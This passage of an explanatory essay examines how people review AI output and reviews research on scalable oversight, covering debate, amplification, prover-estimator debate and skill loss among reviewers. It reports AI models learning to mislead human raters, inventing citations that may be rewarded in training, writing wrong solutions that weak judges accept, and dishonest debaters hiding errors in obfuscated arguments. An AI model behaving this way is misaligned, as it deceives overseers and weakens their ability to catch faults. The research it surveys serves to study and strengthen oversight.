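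Changes to large programs have the same problem. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that maintainers of real software projects, who decide which changes to accept, would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' changes that passed the automatic tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder. Their reasons for rejection included poor code and failure to do the main job, and daily.dev also lists damage to unrelated parts of the program. A reviewer who looked only at the changed lines could easily miss that damage.

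METR accounted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, but the agents could not revise their work after criticism, whereas a human programmer could. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result is therefore better evidence of how much the tests missed than of how good agents are now.

### Checks that cost nearly as much as the work

Checking the report's sales forecast properly means finding out who buys bolts, what they pay and whether they would switch suppliers. That is most of the work of making a good forecast. Other parts of the report are easier to check, since anyone can add up a column of figures or look up whether a cited article exists.

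Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people without specialist knowledge could judge answers from an unreliable AI model. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and people got 55% right by themselves. They then spent about seven minutes on each question, mostly questioning a model they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose to 71%. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of them.

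People in the second study had more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an AI's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They got 73% to 74% of the answers right. Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI's answer and got 73%. Checking an answer took about as long as finding one from scratch and was no more accurate. This comparison is rough because the group without AI answers had only ten people, whose scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

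The freelancers earned $17.50 a question, so an organisation would pay $1,750 to have 100 answers checked. It would end up with about 74 correct answers, compared with 75 if it had accepted them all unread.

The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. People who found support for any claim in the answer may have treated that as support for its conclusion. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms that the consultant's report gives the town's correct population may trust its recommendation a little more, even though the recommendation has little to do with the population.

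Half of the freelancers received an AI-written list of questions to look into. The list did not make them more accurate, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. An expert might also have checked the answers much faster than these freelancers did. The effort needed for a check also depends on the kind of output, and some work is hard to do but easy to check. For example, as Gong and colleagues point out, a formal system can verify a mathematical proof and a computer can run code against tests.

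### Output trained to win approval

An AI's report may depend on what earlier raters liked, whereas a bolt's thickness does not depend on the gauge an inspector uses. If raters prefer answers that merely look right, training on their ratings can reward the appearance of quality, even if no one intends to deceive them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on human ratings can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on part of this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They re-examined an experiment in which a model answered questions about a story. The automatic grader that rewarded the model had no access to the story, and the model was given a version so short that in about 87% of cases it did not contain enough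 information to answer the question.

Chandna and colleagues gave both the grader and the model the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the effect disappeared. They corrected only one of the original experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but question how much this happens in ordinary training.

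Other studies have found a similar effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its answers got the top rating, but it also used more misleading language. For example, evasive wording rose by about 9.8% on a test of political neutrality.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested for invented citations, a fault that might well appear in a consultant's report. Twelve versions of openly available models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made the trained models invent far more. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the training had rewarded fake citations was "possibly, but not proven", because a model might also invent sources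 simply by trying to follow an instruction to provide them.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain mathematically what a reviewer loses when convincing work becomes cheap to produce. The strength of the evidence that a report's appearance gives about its quality is

P(looks convincing, if sound) / P(looks convincing, if faulty).

Suppose 90% of sound reports look convincing, and a reviewer rejects every report that does not. The reviewer then rejects 10% of sound reports, which is the false alarm rate. If only 10% of faulty reports look convincing, the reviewer catches 90% of them, nine times the false alarm rate. If an AI makes 90% of faulty reports look convincing too, the reviewer catches only 10% of them, the same as the false alarm rate.

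Equal rates define rubber-stamping, yet this reviewer may have read every word. In the argument from Ford's factories, rubber-stamping happens because people stop paying attention to simple, repetitive work. Here the cause is neither simple work nor lapsed attention, so breaks and warnings would not help. Better presentation wouldn't help either, as Kamitani and Shirakawa show, because it adds no information about whether the report is right. The reviewer has to get that information elsewhere, such as from the client's accounts or a call to a supplier, which brings back the time and effort of checking.

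Their argument is theoretical, and the ratio is probably still above 1 for most work. They cite an early test by Gao and colleagues in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT-generated scientific abstracts for genuine ones. The reviewers could still recognise most of the generated abstracts, though recognising AI-written text differs from recognising a false claim.

### Attentive people who make the result worse

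If inattention were the main problem, people would pass on whatever the AI gave them. Their results would then improve as the AI improved. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that this did not happen in a trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks such as revising a financial report on a company's expansion, either alone or with one of 13 AI models, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. For the tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali also had the models work alone:

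| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.52 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3–3.7 |
| People with a model, weak or strong | about 4.35 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to above 6 |

The models' grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, but the grades of people who used the models did not rise. People improved on the weaker models' work, but with the strongest models they submitted worse work than those models produced alone.

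Careless approval would have made scores rise with the quality of the model. If half of the users had submitted the model's answer unread and the other half had ignored it, the average would have been about 3.5 with a weak model and about 4.75 with one that scored 6 alone. Users also had good reason to try, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30. Copying the best models' answers would usually have earned them the bonus. Merali concludes that people can improve work that is slightly better than their own, but pull much better work down towards their own level. Their judgement and editing limited the results, since they changed good work without recognising that it was good.

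Merali infers the harmful editing from the averages, and the gap may have other causes. People worked with the models through a chat window, so some may have described the task badly and got a worse draft than the model could have produced. The gap would then still reflect limited human skill, but in describing the task rather than in reviewing the output.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the AI identified every severe case of this dangerous narrowing of a heart valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of them. The cardiologists' reports changed little after the AI's advice, and the most experienced cardiologists were especially unlikely to change theirs.

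People also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI gave its own answer for each recording. The physicians knew that it had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests, but not that it would get steadily worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

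The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians were right only when they overruled it, which they did 58% of the time. They were far from rubber-stamping its answers, since that would have left them with none right. But in the first block they were less accurate than the AI, so they must also have overruled some of its correct answers.

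Half of the physicians had to record their own judgement before they saw the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them, but in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first judgements had not become less accurate over the four blocks, but in some cases they had reached the right answer and then given it up. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but there is no sign that judging first helped. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes other research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion first, so the best order may depend on the task.

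The physicians lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. A single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, so the malfunction becomes clear only over many recordings.

More than a third of the study's "physicians" were final-year medical students. In the last block, the pictures of the sound came from a different recording, so the effect of that mismatch cannot be separated from the effect of the AI's errors. But *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found similar deference in a different task. Physicians trusted an AI's wrong classifications of patients despite having information that contradicted them. In one of the two experiments, they did not notice that the treatment they were giving had no effect on anyone.

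Merali's professionals changed good work, while the physicians accepted bad answers. Both groups needed a better way to tell good outputs from bad ones, because telling them to be more sceptical, or more trusting, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

### Skilled review or easy checks

The consultancy could respond to these difficulties by having an experienced partner read the whole report and question its reasoning. Review would then remain skilled work that is hard to divide into smaller tasks. Or the consultancy could give a junior employee a checklist to confirm that the figures add up, every chart has a label, and the report cites at least twenty sources. This would be more like a factory inspection, but the employee would check only what is easy to see.

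Some organisations still appear to need skilled review. The software maintainers found serious faults that the automatic tests had missed. In cardiology, AI can now draft reports on heart ultrasounds, but cardiologists still review the drafts. Buzby (2026) describes a trial of this in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*. The AI's interpretations were about as good as human ones, and the reviewing cardiologists could not tell the AI's drafts from human ones. The review took less time but was still a cardiologist's job. Because the drafts are so similar, a cardiologist cannot rely on style to tell which ones need a more careful reading.

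A skilled reviewer can find a fault that nobody has thought to look for, as the discovery of the missing story in the 2024 experiment shows. A major conference had already published the paper, and Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on it. When they repeated the experiment, their models chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. This seemed odd, so they read the code and found that the stories had been cut short. Each run to test their correction took eight specialised processors about three days.

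Now that reviewers have found the fault, anyone could add "Can the grader see the story?" to a checklist. Skilled review can produce simple checks like this, but only for faults someone has already found.

Checkers who test only what is easy to see can end up favoring models that invent sources. Naboulsi built an automatic scorer that judged answers only by the visible features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. These models also invented far more citations. A junior employee who judged the consultant's report by counting its sources would make the same mistake.

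People already do some review this way. Google, for example, encouraged raters to judge only the parts of an answer they understood. A software team that accepted every change that passed the tests would accept about twice as many as METR's maintainers would. Researchers have also designed methods for dividing a judgement that, unlike a checklist of whatever is easiest to test, are meant to preserve what matters in it.

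An easy check can also become less useful over time, even if the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are faulty, and the checklist covers the faults in 25 of them. A perfect checker rejects those 25. The developer then trains the AI to avoid these rejections, and it stops making the mistakes on the list. Only 75 of 1,000 reports are now faulty, but the checker approves all 1,000, with a hit rate and a false alarm rate of zero. The approval rate has risen from 97.5% to 100%, and the check no longer distinguishes faulty reports from sound ones.

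The likelier result probably depends on how soon a bad decision affects the people who made it. A bolt that is too thick will not fit, and the customer will complain within days. Software maintainers have to deal with problems in the code they accept, so they have a reason to review it well. If the second bolt factory loses money five years later, the cause might be the report, a recession or bad management. The client may never find out whether the consultancy reviewed the report carefully, so the consultancy could replace the partner with the checklist and lose little business.

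## Can a hard judgement be divided into easy ones?

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, hope to supervise AI by dividing judgements much further than Ford divided assembly. They think that a question too hard for anyone to judge directly can often be divided into questions that people can judge, with AI doing most of the dividing. But dividing a review can also hide problems, since ten people who each check one section of a consultant's report will miss a contradiction between two sections.

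*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes this idea. Ought wanted to know whether people could solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers "who don't know the big picture". A person with fifteen minutes and a computer can look up a fact or do a calculation, but can't learn enough about an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a question about it. Factored cognition would break that question into pieces small enough for one person to finish in fifteen minutes.

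### Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which trains an AI on hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version, in which a person answers a question with a model's help and the developer trains the model to imitate their joint answer. The person then tries to answer a harder question with the improved model.

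Suppose the question is whether the bolt company should build a second factory:

1. People answer small questions, such as what a tonne of steel costs or how many bolts the company sold last year. The developer trains a model to answer such questions the way they do.
2. A person takes on a larger question, whether a second factory would make a profit. They ask the model about sales, prices, running costs and the cost of the building, and combine its four answers.
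3. The developer trains a new model to give that combined answer directly.
4. The person turns to the original question and asks the new model four questions as large as the one about profit. One might be whether extending the old factory would be cheaper.

Each answer in the last step stands in for four smaller ones. After five rounds, an answer would draw on 4⁵, or 1,024, small questions, although nobody would have asked more than four at a time. The researcher Beth Barnes described the model on the podcast AXRP (2021) as imitating a tree of people who pass parts of a question to one another.

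But whoever combines the answers has to ask the right questions, and separate questions about sales and prices could miss the link between them.

Leike and colleagues proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In this method, people grade the AI's work instead of helping to produce it. They first train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided. The assistant then helps them grade a harder task, and those grades train the next assistant. One assistant might check the sales figures in the consultant's report while another checks its citations, so that a person could grade the whole report. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), each level relies on feedback from the level below, so a mistake in training an early assistant can spread to the levels above it.

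In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed, two AIs argue about an answer and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program, while a second AI looks for faults:

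1. The reviewing AI claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The AI that wrote the code goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewing AI disputes a single step, which uses a library of ready-made code.
4. The writing AI cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewing AI replies that the company runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

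The human judge looks up the version number and knows who is right, without having understood the rest of the change.

This could greatly reduce the amount of checking. An argument that splits in two at each of twenty levels ends in about a million small steps, but a debate follows only one path through it, which has twenty steps. Irving and colleagues showed mathematically that with perfect debaters, a judge could settle much harder questions this way than by checking a complete written answer. In their much more modest first experiment, two AIs competed to convince an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

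### Early tests of divided judgement

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim, whether it was true or false, with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Without seeing the review or the other steps, judges estimated how likely a step was to be right. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

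The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than guessing. The most favourable way of combining the judgements let the most doubtful judge more or less decide each step. With it, the divided review rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones, so it was right 69% of the time. However, Ought chose this method after seeing the results. A more ordinary setting was right 59% of the time, and rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

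Some false claims passed because the evidence against them was spread across the whole review. One was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the second expert could hardly show this in a short quotation. For eight of the nine false claims that passed under the ordinary setting, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. Dividing the argument made the steps shorter, but judges still had to read carefully.

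In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI divided the work by a fixed rule. An algorithm cut books, mostly novels, into short passages. The language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. The people who trained it judged each summary only against the text it directly summarised, so they could judge the later stages without reading the book. Having them read it would have made each piece of training data more than fifty times as expensive.

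For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. They gave over 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven, a score some human-written summaries also received, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single stage, because errors from every stage accumulated. Someone who checks a summary only against the summaries it was made from cannot tell when one of those is wrong.

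They also can't easily tell what matters to the book as a whole. A version of the model that only imitated human examples wrote an eight-sentence summary of Barack Obama's memoir, and two of the sentences were about a woman called Laura who had breast cancer. She was probably important in the passage where she appeared, but she mattered little to the book.

Both experiments used models that are now outdated. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, whereas current models can take in a whole novel. But judging a passage without its context would still be difficult, however good the model was.

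### The arithmetic of many small checks

Ought's method rejected most of the true claims partly because each claim had to pass several judgements. If a verdict needs *n* independent checks, and each is right with probability *r*, the chance that all of them are right is *r*ⁿ. For fifty checks that are each 98% reliable, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For a 90% chance that all fifty are right, each would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

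The verdict's accuracy depends on how the organisation combines the checks. Suppose it rejects a report if any of the fifty checks fails. It then rejects about 64% of sound reports, because all fifty checks pass only 36% of the time. A report with one faulty step passes only 0.7% of the time, because the checker must miss that step and pass the other 49 (0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹).

An organisation might well find that too expensive and let a report pass with up to two failed checks. About 92% of sound reports would then pass, but so would 75% of reports with one faulty step. Each checker still catches 98% of the faults put in front of them, but the organisation cannot tell a real fault from the false alarms that fifty checks produce.

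Repeating each check can solve this if the checkers make different mistakes. In the table, three people make each check and the majority decides. In the last row, half of each person's errors are on items that mislead everyone.

| Who makes each check | One check right | All fifty right |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 98% | 36% |
| Three people with independent errors | 99.9% | 94% |
| Three people who share half their errors | 99.0% | 60% |

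If checkers are all wrong about the same 1% of items, even a thousand people per check could not raise the last figure much above 60%.

AI judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, *k* judges are worth about

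*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. For these models φ was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than 1/φ, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. By a rougher estimate, ten people were worth four to six votes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models. The best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes.

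### Recent tests of debate

Debate avoids much of this arithmetic, since the judge decides only the disputed points. But the judge must recognise which debater is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Some then chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half had started with a false belief about the general subject.

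Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The debate clearly made people more accurate than before, but not clearly better than chance. The 57.6% represents 53 right answers out of 92, and coin tosses would land at least that far from half about one time in six. The evidence from other participants is stronger. After reading a debate, 63% of the people who were about to discuss it in groups chose correctly.

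The discussion itself did not improve accuracy, but voting did. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers in weighted votes, 65.3% of the group verdicts were right. Panels of AI judges gained little from voting, and seven judges were no more accurate than three. Among single AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

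A debater can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a technique, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, that was meant to exploit a bias. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side. A debater's share of the verdicts would therefore be about 17 points higher when that debater used the technique than when the opponent did.

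Liu and colleagues gave these techniques to both the right and the wrong sides, so the shift did not depend on which side was right. The figure may exaggerate the effect of ordinary rhetoric because they kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also could not isolate the effect of any single technique.

Whether a critic helps depends on the judge as well as the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI judges decided whether a stronger model had solved a programming or logic problem correctly. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked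 the critic's claims. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge and the judge tended to repeat its claims instead of checking them.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a judge in a debate can accept the critic's argument without checking it, just as a reviewer can with the original work. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, and that further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

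In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Google model. The model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged them without seeing the correct answers. When the judge worked without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training continued. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and held up through much more training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

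This success required limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. But the limit also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults fully. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that, instead of competing, the AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

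### When nobody can find the faulty step

In all these experiments, a critic or an opponent could in principle point to what was wrong, but sometimes neither side can. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem, which they encountered in 2020 when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was false.

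Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none and divides this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below a certain size and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but cannot say which without finding a factor. If the honest debater picks one at random, the dishonest debater divides it again, and nearly every small claim the judge examines will be true.

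The honest debater can only insist that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge has no easy way to tell the two cases apart. Random checks would not help much, because if one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking fifty of them finds it 5% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would work for long, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. In the physics debates, though, they found no feature that reliably separated dishonest arguments from honest ones, which were also long and depended on many steps. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which is difficult for a person.

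Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate in reply. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, so it does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover earns points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error.

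Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still maintain that one is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. The estimator no longer loses just because it cannot find the error.

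Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can match the prover on average with a comparable amount of computing. But the amount of computing in their proof grows at least as fast as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step, so going from two subclaims to ten multiplies it by more than ten million.

The guarantee that an honest prover can win also requires that the AI can answer every subclaim in its own argument correctly and that the person's judgement at the end is right. The argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, for some fairly small number ρ.

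Their example is the claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds do, the majority survives even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless, and ρ is 4. A 2% chance of error in each study then gives the conclusion at most an 8% risk of failure. For a conclusion that needs all of its fifty subclaims to be true, ρ is 50, and the same 2% chance could make failure certain if no two errors occurred together.

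When an honest argument is not stable, the estimator can defeat it by casting a little doubt on many of its steps. The method then rejects a true conclusion, which is safer than accepting a false one but does not help someone who needs an answer. The result is also theoretical and does not establish whether training would lead AIs to play this way.

### Computer-checked proof

A long mathematical proof can fail because of one wrong step, so it gains little from a method that relies on stability. But mathematics has something closer to a go/no-go gauge. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks the last line of a long proof as reliably as the first. Running the check usually takes far less work than finding the proof, and the person who runs it does not need to understand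 any of the steps.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a program sorts lists, but requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

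The paper on prover-estimator debate shows how the two kinds of error can occur together. Its July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem that three of the paper's authors found. The earlier version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one subclaim is given others, and the theorem did not hold under that definition. The corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

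A proof checker would not have accepted a formal proof of the earlier theorem, because no valid proof existed. But it could not have supplied the definition to use instead. The authors had to choose one that made the theorem true and still expressed the idea of an argument that does not depend on tiny differences. If they had chosen a definition that hardly any real argument satisfies, the checker would still have accepted the proof, and every individual check would have been correct, as with a gauge cut to the wrong limits.

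Formal proof therefore removes the repetitive part of the review and leaves a small part that requires expertise. Reading a page of definitions is much less work than reading a hundred pages of proof, but the reader has to know the subject well enough to notice a missing condition. The method also works only where someone can state the requirement formally. Nobody has defined a good investment precisely enough for a machine to prove that the bolt company should build its factory.

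### Who divides the work

Ford's engineers chose how to divide the magneto and knew how the finished part had to work. In the methods for dividing judgement, the choice falls to very different people, programs or AIs:

| | Who chooses the division | Who puts the pieces together | What the small task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's magneto line | Engineers | The workers along the line | Steady attention, little skill |
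| Ought's film reviews | An expert who has read the whole review | A rule that every step must pass | Careful reading |
| OpenAI's book summaries | An algorithm | The model, under people who see only its direct input | Careful reading |
| Debate | The AIs, as they argue | A judge, who rules on the disputed points | Enough knowledge to check those points |
| Computer-checked proof | Whoever writes the proof | The checking program | Nothing for the steps, expertise for the statement |

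Debate differs most from Ford's system, because an AI under review helps decide which small questions the judge sees. This resembles letting a supplier choose which dimensions of its parts the inspector will measure. An opponent with the opposite interest offers some protection, but in the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can divide a claim so that the opponent cannot find the fault. OpenAI's algorithm was not designed to hide anything, but it also divided the book without regard to its subject.

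Babbage's example of Prony's tables is closer to what factored cognition is meant to achieve than the magneto line is, because competent mathematicians prepared the calculators' work and checked the results. But an organisation uses amplification or debate because it has nobody who can judge the whole answer. The AI that divides the question then has to supply the skill that Prony's mathematicians did, and people may not be able to tell whether it divided the question well.

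The small tasks also differ from those in Ford's factories. Ought's judges had to notice missing evidence, and a judge of the debate about code would have to know how to find out which version of the library the company was running. A judge who answered hundreds of such questions a day could still stop paying attention. But each question in a debate comes with an objection, so the judge has less reason than a factory inspector to expect that nothing is wrong. The greater danger is that the judge will side with whichever AI argues more persuasively.

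## Does reviewing instead of doing erode the skill to review?

Ford's inspectors could check a shaft without knowing how to make one, because engineers and toolmakers had built the skill into the gauge. A partner at a consultancy has no such tool for checking an AI's report on a second bolt factory. The partner can tell that a sales forecast is too optimistic because they have written many forecasts and seen some turn out wrong. If an AI writes the forecasts from now on, the partner will get out of practice and junior consultants will never get practice writing them.

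This is skill loss, not the deskilling of jobs that Braverman described, because the partner's job needs as much skill as before. (Medical researchers usually call skill loss "deskilling" too.)

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. But physical skills decline without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may handle the plant like a novice. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

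Operators also find it harder to recall how the plant works when they seldom use that knowledge. They learn it only by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. Former manual operators monitored many of the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

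Even monitoring an automatic system is difficult. Engineers install the system because it controls the process better than the operator does, then ask the operator to judge whether it is working properly. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Operators get regular practice from frequent alarms but almost none at a plant that rarely fails. At one automated plant, the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were there.

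The paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements. Someone reviewing a report also has more time than an operator who must steady a chemical process within minutes, so Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply to the consultancy better than those about manual control.

### When approvals become training data

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and doubting what they read, which are the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

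Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have:

1. A user who is tired or out of practice approves an agent's plan because the explanation reads well.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training.
3. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Users find faults harder to notice in such plans, so their next approvals are even less informative.

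An AI can learn to please its raters even if their skill never changes. In this loop, the raters also get worse, partly because of what the AI has learned, and this can happen without any developer intending it.

Mitchell and colleagues did not measure the loop or give an example in which all four steps occurred. They also treat tiredness and skill loss together, though rest reverses only the tiredness. They point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AIs, which they take as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct mistakes. But this shift would also weaken the loop, because fewer careless human approvals would end up in the training data.

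### Do experts lose skill?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The date of each examination then determined whether the doctors used the AI. In examinations without it, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

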